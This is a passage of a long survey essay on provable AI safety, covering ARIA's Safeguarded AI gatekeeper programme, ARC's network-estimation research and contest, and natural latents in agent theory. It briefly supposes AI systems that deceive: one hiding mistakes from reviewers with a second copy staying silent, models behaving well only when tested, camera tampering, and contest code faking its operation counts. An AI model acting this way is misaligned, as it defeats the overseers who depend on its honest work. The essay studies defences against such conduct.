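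Omohundro was more convincing about cost. He conceded that the rarity of formal methods was some evidence of serious obstacles, but he expected AI to remove many of them. He cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving was correct, and the verification of 123 libraries in a few weeks is a good start toward the applications he predicted. Slowness and expense are now much weaker reasons to doubt formal verification than they were in 2024.

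He also argued that people don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This has held up well for software. The October project went further than his argument required, because Claude proved properties of libraries that nobody had designed to be verified. It is less clear how the advice applies to neural networks, whose designers don't choose what the individual numbers mean.

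Another objection in the comments was that proving a program will never harm others is far out of reach for formal verification. A program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But a proof that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet would need to cover every system the program might ever contact, and every sequence of innocent-looking requests that could break one of them. The commenter thought the same problem would be much harder still for synthetic DNA that might harm human biology.

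When proofs are easy to produce, it may be possible to avoid the problem for computers by verifying the database server instead. The specification then only has to list what the server must withstand, without defining harm in general. That resembles what Claude proved about the libraries. It is also close to Omohundro's actual plan, which was to verify software, cryptography and hardware so that a hostile AI could not break them, and to use verified hardware to control how much computing AI systems get.

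But he also wanted to make social mechanisms safe from manipulation. People have no source code to verify, so nobody can prove that an employee will never be talked into handing over a password. Biology raises the same difficulty. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic says some proposals of this type would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Protecting existing infrastructure might also not be enough. One commenter pointed out that a hostile AI with good robots could build its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His safe end states require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then was the riskiest. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says that this cannot replace work on AI safety. It predicts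 that developers who built verified tools instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors building the latter.

Omohundro's most practical suggestion is that an untrusted AI could hand over a design with a checkable proof that the design meets certain goals. This is already realistic for something like a patch to libexpat, where the goal is that no input causes a crash. It would not work for a request to run a company without harming anyone, because nobody could write down the statement for the AI to prove.

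## World models: the Safeguarded AI programme

If an AI runs a power grid, opening a switch might be harmless on a mild night but cut off a hospital during a storm, so the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, needs a world model as well as a specification and a verifier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put the framework into practice. ARIA changed the programme's aims when AI improved faster than its director had expected.

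Under the framework, an AI system can act only with a proof that, if the world model is right, the chance of breaking the specification stays below a set limit. The programme's founding document, by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. It gives an example of a specification, which in words is:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

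One could estimate this probability by running the world model twice for each possible set of unknown conditions, such as the weather, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. If a storm blacks out the hospital in both runs, the AI did not cause the blackout. Somebody still has to define "harm", so the specification gap remains.

Nobody has to understand the AI itself. It may be easier to write a readable model of the AI's environment than a readable version of a capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

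"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

### A certificate for a water tank

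The verifier needs evidence that it can check quickly, which researchers call a certificate. A small example shows how one works.

Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The tank has a drain, and the fuller the tank is, the faster it drains. If *x* is the depth in metres and *u*(*x*) is the inflow that the network chooses at that depth, the depth changes at a rate of

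*u*(*x*) − 0.5*x* metres per hour.

This formula is the world model. The specification is that a tank starting with at most 4 metres of water never reaches 10 metres. A certificate can rule out an overflow for all time, whereas simulating the tank for a thousand days would leave open the possibility of an overflow later.

One type of certificate is a barrier function, which assigns a number *B* to every state of the system. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) lists three conditions that it must meet. For the tank, *B*(*x*) = *x* − 8 works:

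1. *B* is zero or less in every starting state. The depth starts at 4 metres or less, so *B* is at most −4.
2. *B* is above zero in every unsafe state. The tank overflows at 10 metres, where *B* is 2.
3. *B* is falling wherever it equals zero. This happens at 8 metres, where the drain removes 4 metres per hour, so the condition holds if the network adds less than 4.

The water would have to rise past 8 metres to overflow, but at 8 metres it is always falling. The only remaining step is to check that the network adds 3 metres of water per hour at that depth. If it does, the proof is complete, regardless of the network's size or its behaviour at other depths.

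Real systems are harder because their state consists of many numbers. The boundary is then a surface instead of a single depth, and the third condition has to hold everywhere on it. Finding a suitable *B* can also be very hard. AI can help by training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. The checker rejects bad guesses, so they do no harm.

Lyapunov functions are closely related to barrier functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) notes that every Lyapunov function provides a family of barrier functions. For instance, a pendulum whose energy only falls can never swing higher than its starting energy allows.

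Large systems would need many certificates that fit together. Suppose the drain feeds a second tank of the same size. The first tank never holds more than 8 metres of water, so its drain never releases more than 4 metres per hour, and the proof for the second tank can assume that its inflow never exceeds that rate. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives general rules for combining proofs in this way. ARIA funded the work, which is still abstract mathematics and leaves practical implementations for later.

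### When the model is wrong

The proof assumes that the tank's drain is clean. If leaves block half the drain, it lowers the water by only 2 metres per hour at a depth of 8 metres. The network still adds 3 metres per hour, so the water rises past the barrier even though the proof is correct under its assumption.

Errors like this can easily dominate the overall risk. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to harm, so

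P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the bound from the proof alone. A better prover would hardly help, because the overall bound would still be about 1% even if the proof's bound fell to one in a billion. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve the overall bound. The true risk may be lower, since many modelling errors do no damage, but the proof doesn't show how much lower.

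The problem gets worse over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that acts in *n* steps, where the model has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model, the system should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is 99% after ten steps but only 37% after a thousand. One of their suggestions is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

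Another is to monitor the system while it runs. If the water in the tank rose when the model predicted it would fall, a gauge would show this and a simple backup controller could shut the inlet. If monitoring caught nine out of ten serious modelling errors in time, the 1% bound would drop to about 0.1%. Monitoring works well for a tank because the error shows up before the damage is done, but it would work badly for a new drug whose side effects appear years later.

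### Building and checking world models

Dalrymple's original plan gave AI a large role in building world models. Fine-tuned AI models would extract data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, turn scientific papers into equations and suggest corrections. Teams of people would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. The plan limited the AI that wrote the world models to roughly human ability, while the AI being controlled could be far more capable. This makes sense because the proof covers the controller's behaviour but assumes the world model is accurate.

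AI could probably speed up much of this work. It could also run simulations, look for cases where two world models disagree and suggest measurements to resolve the disagreement. But world models have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which rejects a bad proof within seconds. An AI that proposes a bad equation for a drain finds out only when somebody measures the drain. The most important errors often concern rare events, such as a once-in-a-century storm, for which there are few measurements.

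Some of the knowledge also has to come from people who do the work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes a team modelling drug companies' supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals before settling on the most promising uses. An AI could conduct such interviews faster, but someone who knows the business would still have to notice when the resulting model was wrong.

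Human behaviour is harder to model than a supply chain. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of a person that is both readable and highly accurate. To avoid having to predict what people will do, they suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. However, if the set includes everything a person might do, the AI may be unable to do anything useful that can be proved safe. If the set is too narrow, the proof won't cover people who act outside it.

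They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can make complicated plans that work, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This seems right, but the model could be inside the AI's own network, where no one can audit it. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because experts can challenge assumptions that are written down.

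The programme planned to begin with easier cases. Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already understood the basic processes, where small changes in the starting conditions didn't make predictions unreliable, and where the main difficulty was that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Balancing a power grid roughly fits this description but running a company doesn't, so success with a grid would have been only weak evidence that anyone could guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI agent.

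### Why ARIA changed course

When ARIA presented the programme in April 2024, it planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in one field, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted the AI to outperform existing operations in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

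He also hoped for a much larger effect. If scientists came to accept that AI with mathematical guarantees was feasible, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world could defend itself against rogue systems. His analysis treats this as a game in which each player can keep to the agreement or race ahead. Under his assumptions, the agreement could be stable if the waiting period lasted less than 15 years and AI behind gatekeepers produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during it.

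The programme had three technical areas: a language and software tools for world models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. The machine learning area was supposed to fine-tune AI models to write world models and search for proofs. It was also supposed to train controllers that were easy to verify. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single organization to do this work from the start of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027.

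ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon arrive "by default", and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer raised the idea of cancelling the award immediately.

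ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. It again cited the speed of AI progress, which had disproved the programme's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful for controlling a dangerous model if people can get the model without one.

In May 2026 the programme published a new thesis by its new director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than expected, which also led ARIA to move the £18 million to the software tools, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The move greatly increased the software budget, as Innovate UK Business Connect's 2025 funding notice,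 *ARIA*, had allotted £14.2 million to the software platform and its user interface.

The first reason has held up well for proofs. Less than a year after the cancellation, Claude proved security properties of 123 software libraries without help from ARIA's machine learning track. A team that started work in early 2026 might well have spent its £18 million on a system that commercial models could soon outperform.

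It is less clear whether AI companies will supply the rest of what ARIA cancelled. They have strong commercial reasons to build AI that writes correct code, but weaker reasons to train controllers that are easy to verify, especially if such controllers perform worse. The new thesis still includes certificates for neural networks, but the programme no longer has a team dedicated to training networks that can be certified.

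The second reason is that even a perfect prover would not have been enough to persuade governments to wait. Faster AI progress made the proofs easier to produce, but it may have made an agreement to wait harder to reach, because a country or company that raced ahead could expect its reward sooner. It also left the programme less time to prepare the demonstration that was supposed to persuade governments.

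The new direction could speed up AI. Dalrymple originally wanted the machine learning work kept secret because it could help people misuse AI, but in the November interview he looked forward to AI companies using ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models. Training on proofs has a safety benefit, because proof checkers are much harder to cheat than tests. But the resulting models would probably also be better at reasoning in general, whatever people used them for.

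### The turn to cybersecurity

Cybersecurity suits the programme partly because it needs a much simpler world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, defines "pure cyber" as operations that only involve sending bits through wires. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how code behaves on hardware, which people can in principle describe completely. DARPA's HACMS project, which Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive, had already shown that verified components are useful in practice.

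The restriction to pure cyber excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampered supplies and physical leaks of information. Pure cyber accounts for only an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even this simpler world is not fully specified. ARIA notes that the only description of a chip's behaviour is often a document of several hundred pages, with ambiguities that emerge when two manufacturers interpret it differently.

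ARIA plans to give three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify important security software. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested one possible target, a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power and water systems. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies something for six weeks, a separate red team attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and picks a new target. The attacks test the proofs' assumptions, such as the list of things an attacker might do. The short cycles also let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves, which a fixed two-year plan would not.

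There are few results so far. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, but in November ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said the winners would be announced "in the coming months". A second round closed on 31 October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice said that applicants would hear by 30 November and that ARIA might fund no one in a given round.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*, most of them still active in August 2026. Together they are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Ammann wants these languages to do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model did for databases in the 1970s. She still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but the whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

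### How reliable the AI helpers must be

ARIA's call for proposals relies on proof checkers to let people benefit from AI's speed without having to trust the AI. Ammann is more cautious in her thesis. She lists how much AI can help the programme as an open question, and says the answer still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". She is also unsure whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

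The call is right about proofs, but using AI to write world models and specifications requires much more trust. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a model of a power grid, and 1% contain a serious mistake. If human reviewers catch 95 of the 100 mistakes, five remain, and any proof that relies on those parts of the model could be worthless. Ammann recognizes this problem. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and part of the programme is building tools to help a small team of people audit them.

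Those tools include AI that looks for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. If the five remaining mistakes are accidents, a second AI might well find most of them. But an AI trying to get a dangerous plan approved could put its mistakes where reviewers were least likely to look, and a second copy of it might not report them. The programme would then need evidence that its AI helpers were honest before relying on the guarantees they had helped to write.

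## Explaining neural networks: the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate how a neural network will behave from the numbers inside it, including how often the network would do something catastrophic. Safeguarded AI, by contrast, was designed so that nobody would have to understand the AI itself. ARC's theoretical work is unusually easy to hand to AI because a computer can score many of the attempts.

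ARC's earlier work asked how to get an AI to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that helps guard a bank by predicting what its security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model might predict a normal picture even though it has somehow registered that the picture is false. The visitor who wrote the account had trouble turning this idea into experiments. ARC's newer, more concrete goal is to predict a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random samples would, using the same amount of computing.

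ARC chose sampling as the rival to beat because sampling works badly for rare events. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine an AI whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold at once is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see the AI cause one catastrophe. A tester who knew that the conditions were independent could instead estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

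This only works if the conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs an explanation of the network's structure that would expose such a trigger. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network. An algorithm would use it to produce the estimate.

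### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on untested behaviour resembling tested behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep the estimate for all other inputs at 0 until there was a structural reason to change it. This is a sensible way to treat an AI that might behave well only when tested.

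The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that good mechanistic estimators exist for every kind of network. Given enough computing to run the network *N* times, and a suitable explanation, the estimator should satisfy

average squared error ≤ variance / *N*,

where the variance measures how much the output changes from input to input. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's own list of numbers.

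ARC's first version of this statement let the explanation contain the answer, so the estimator could copy it. Neyman and colleagues fixed this by requiring one explanation to help with randomly chosen questions about the network. Under another version of the conjecture, finding the explanation takes about as much computing as training the network, so a company would pay roughly twice as much as for training alone.

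### Estimates for random networks

A single artificial neuron shows how one can find an average without sampling. Suppose the neuron has two independent inputs, *x* and *y*, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes 3*x* + 4*y*, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is normally distributed with variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5, and the neuron's average output is

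5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Sampling would take about 10,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.03.

The next layer is harder. Its inputs are never negative, so they aren't normally distributed. They are also correlated, because they come from neurons that share inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a method called cumulant propagation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The method carries a summary of the neurons' outputs from layer to layer. The summary starts with averages and covariances, and can include higher-order terms that describe how far the outputs are from a normal distribution. Adding terms makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

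The paper's main theorem is about networks with random weights that nobody has trained. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, one run takes about *n*² operations, and sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs to reach a typical error of *ε*. The costs are therefore proportional to

- *n*²/*ε*² for sampling;
- *n*/*ε*² for the best version of cumulant propagation.

With a thousand neurons per layer, the new method would need about a thousandth of the computation, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and neurons that apply a polynomial to their input. The guarantee holds on average over random networks, so the method can fail badly on an unusual one.

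In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that minor operations take up most of the running time in their current code.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs. That many runs would usually include no cases of such an event.

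### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron, within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd computes the reference answers by running each network on a billion random inputs. The score is the squared error against that reference, multiplied by the share of the budget used, which is counted as at least 10%. To stop entrants from tuning their programs to particular networks, AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by re-running the final entries on new networks.

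The starter kit included three baselines. According to AIcrowd's published figures, guessing zero for every neuron gave an error of about 0.83, carrying only averages through the network gave about 0.00075, and also carrying covariances gave about 0.000037.

After a warm-up with eight layers, Phase 1 used 32 layers of 256 neurons. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), an entrant's survey of the published methods, concludes that cumulant methods could not compete with sampling at this depth, even with higher-order terms added. Several teams used the analytic estimate to make sampling more efficient instead of replacing it. The top-scoring entrants had published nothing when the survey appeared.

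For Phase 2 the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, openly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method, relative to the variance, is at most proportional to

(*L*/*n*)^*K*,

where *L* is the number of layers and *K* is the highest order of term in the summary. The change cut *L*/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64, so with third-order terms the bound fell by a factor of 8³ = 512. Sampling gained almost nothing, because both budgets allowed about 65,000 runs of the network.

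An entrant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, shows the same pattern. The table gives the error of the entrant's analytic method divided by the error of sampling with the same amount of compute, so figures below 1 mean the analytic method was more accurate.

| Layers | 64 neurons per layer | 256 neurons per layer | 1,024 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
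| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

Phase 2 closed on 17 October, with the winners due on 15 November. The public leaderboard already showed a large improvement. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry ranked about tenth, with an error of 0.000000021. ARC's covariance baseline had an error of 0.0000039 on the same networks, about 180 times higher. By 504aldo's measurements, analytic methods now beat sampling about 200-fold. That is good evidence for ARC's approach in wide, fairly shallow random networks, though the organisers had picked that shape to suit it.

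### How much the entrants left to AI

ARC encouraged entrants to use AI as much as they liked. It partly wanted to learn how far AI could get by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means making many small changes and keeping those that improve the score.

Some entrants left most of the work to AI. 504aldo, who worked alone, reports choosing the directions, running the experiments and deciding what to submit, while Claude wrote every line of the estimator, every test script and the research log. Henry (2026) disclosed in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that in Phase 1 Claude had also proposed experiments and drafted the report, while he directed the research and reviewed the results. Another Phase 1 entrant, commenting on *A technique census of Phase 1*, felt "kind of worthless" because AI had done the bulk of the work.

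This produced improvements, but not always an understanding of why they worked. The fourth-order terms took too much computation for 504aldo's entry to track in full. Replacing most of them with a multiple of the covariances, using one number per layer, halved the error without adding computation. Nobody knows why this works. Claude offered an explanation, which 504aldo labelled as not validated.

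When another entrant tested the rule, it held almost perfectly in the first layer but failed in deeper ones. 504aldo replied that the two entrants had measured different quantities, and corrected a separate labelling mistake that the test had revealed. Publishing 25 failed ideas along with the code also helped others, one of whom used the breakdown of compute use to save about another 3.5%.

ARC seems to have expected that a method could score well without containing a good idea. It set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding, and it chooses the winner at its own discretion. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in "opaque LLM-optimized code".

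AI can also improve a score by cheating. ARC warned at the start that entrants could fool the tool that counts operations, for instance by changing the counts held in memory. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside that tool and added automated checks, with AI agents and then people reviewing suspicious entries. The contest needed these rules and checks even though its goal can be written in one line of mathematics.

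### Trained networks and real data

ARC studies random networks as practice for trained ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the full plan. ARC would watch a network during training, record structure as it appears and give that information to an estimator. The estimator would then calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and further training would reduce that chance.

ARC wants to watch the training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an analyst who saw only the finished network would have no chance of explaining it. Needing to watch the training could be a practical problem. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out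 that a company might only be adding further training to a model it had built earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to start the training again from the beginning.

ARC is still unsure what form the recorded structure should take. One idea is to describe a network by a short program that would recreate it. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without human training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so ARC imagines supplementing it with longer programs that run faster. In the overview, an ARC researcher calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

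ARC had made a start by late 2025, when Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. These networks are still very far from language models.

Another difficulty is that the contest's inputs follow a known normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real data, such as what people type into a chatbot. ARC accepts that it must learn this distribution from samples. It considers this safe because, although training may have shaped a model to fool people, nothing has shaped the input data for that purpose. In the simplest case, one could use samples to estimate the average of a normal distribution and then calculate the network's behaviour from the fitted distribution. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

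The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an output is, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Defining this function is the specification problem again, and the overview calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan could also include a tool to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, for example by tampering with a camera. The overview says that nobody at ARC seems able to explain how the tool would work.

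### Which stages AI could take over

AI can already do much of the third stage, deriving results, at least for random networks. Sampling can test ARC's estimates, which Lean can't check because they aren't proofs, and a bad estimator gets a bad score within minutes. ARC also thinks this work divides well among people studying different kinds of network, so it should suit a large team of AI agents.

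The second stage, stating the problem precisely, is easy once somebody has chosen a kind of network and input. Researchers could also score part of the fourth stage, because they can sample trained networks too. ARC hesitated to build a contest on trained networks because entrants could fit a predictor to thousands of examples in advance. Such a predictor might score very well without analysing the mechanism behind the behaviour, and it might fail on a model that was hiding something.

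The score also stops working for the rarest events. A billion samples would contain about a thousand cases of a one-in-a-million event, enough to check an estimate, but almost certainly none of an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸. People would have to trust the estimate because the method had worked on more common events and they had reason to think it would keep working, but a hidden trigger could make it fail.

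That leaves the first stage mostly to people. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and no settled idea of what counts as structure. AI could quickly test proposed definitions on small networks, but a high score would not show that the definition was right.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of its agenda, and he published his objections in 2025. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC and its research agenda, answered several of them in 2026. Three of the objections concern what an explanation should contain.

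A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. Nothing inside the model explains this further, so an explanation of the model has to accept some facts as given. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts an explanation may accept.

Christiano replies that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational setting such as chess, including why losing a queen lowers a network's chance of winning. The method can take only facts about outside data as given, and it should prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply is more definite than ARC's earlier position, and faster research could help test it. AI agents could train many small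 networks with known hidden faults and see whether the explanations reveal them. This test isn't possible yet because ARC has no general method for explaining trained networks.

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. Matolcsi thought it would be extremely hard to direct the search to the right places.

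ARC no longer thinks an explanation has to include every detail. Christiano says it would cover all the structure the model has learned, using roughly as many numbers as the model has. The estimator would work out unimportant details when a question required them. Faster research could help most with this objection, because it is partly about how much computing an explanation needs. Researchers could measure how that amount grows as networks get larger. If it grew much faster than the computing needed for training, the plan would probably be hopeless for large models.

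An AI's success at a task may depend on things outside it, such as a working search engine or a person's help. Matolcsi doubted that an analysis of the AI's weights could account for this. He also worried about explanations that rely on goals. People expect food in a shop because competent staff want to stock the shelves, and that is a good explanation. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

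Christiano would learn facts about the environment by training a model to predict them, much as the AI does. If the AI builds another AI, he offers no guarantee that the new one will be aligned. Faster theory helps least here, because some of the missing facts require measurements of the world, as they did for Safeguarded AI, and because somebody has to decide when a goal is an acceptable explanation.

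Matolcsi also doubted a more basic assumption, that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reasonably short explanation. During his time at ARC, the team could not find a simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which most mathematicians expected to be true. It says that certain grids of 1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. AI could help a great deal in testing the assumption by searching for short arguments behind many such conjectures and seeing how often it finds one.

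### Christiano's odds

Christiano announced on LessWrong on 4 August 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director. He guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. These include finding explanations of trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network.

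He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%, a relative cut of 2%. This is smaller than the 10% chance of success because success would not remove all the risk, and ARC might have succeeded later without the current work. As an invented example, if success would halve the risk, and the next few years' work raised the chance of success from 6% to 10%, the relative cut would be 4% × 50% = 2%. A project that will probably fail could therefore still be worth a lot.

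The estimates are personal judgements, and Matolcsi's differ enormously. He gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance, though he admits this might sound overconfident. The results on random networks are a reason to move somewhat toward Christiano's view, but they don't address Matolcsi's main objections, which concern trained models. In 2025 he said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

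AI may help to settle the disagreement sooner. When Christiano returned, ARC's researchers already used AI extensively. He was advertising for an "automation lead", an engineer who would build better tools, organise the use of AI and secure access to models and computing. He wanted ARC to automate its own technical work as quickly as possible instead of leaving the problem to later AI, partly because he expects people to be badly overstretched by then. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

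## Agent theory: natural latents and problems without a definition

Agent theorists, who study goals, beliefs and choices in general, have no measure of progress like the score in ARC's contest. *My research agenda in agent foundations* asks, for example, how to tell whether a machine learning system is or contains an agent.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a partial answer. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will respond to a cold room by making it colder. A system that kept succeeding after changes like this would need some information about what causes what. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this claim. Suppose researchers alter a system's environment in many ways, tell it about each change, and find that it still makes nearly the best choices. Then, under some technical conditions, anyone who knows the system's goal can work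 out a causal model of its environment from its choices alone.

The theorem doesn't show where the system keeps such a model, or whether it contains one in any recognizable form. It also requires knowing the goal. If we don't know what a man wants his umbrella for, we can't tell whether he carries it on a dry day because he expects rain or because he dislikes the sun.

An AI's model of the world might also use concepts that people don't have. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the theory of natural latents to deal with this problem. It has produced precise conjectures, and AI helped prove an important one in 2026. Other problems in agent theory, such as logical counterfactuals, have no agreed statement for a prover to work on.

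### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable has a translation into Bob's terms.

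Their answer is that her variable, Λ, must meet two conditions. For observations *X*₁ and *X*₂, these are:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two observations are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a good example of a natural latent. Two distant parts of a tank have the same temperature, so measuring either part reveals it. Once someone knows the temperature, they can't learn anything more about the molecules in one part from the positions of the molecules in the other.

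In a smaller example, two cameras watch a lamp that is on half the time, and each sends a two-digit message. The first digit is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if off. The second is random interference, like a separate coin flip in each camera. The messages might be 10 and 11, or 01 and 00, but their first digits always match.

The table compares three choices of Λ. It measures errors in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip.

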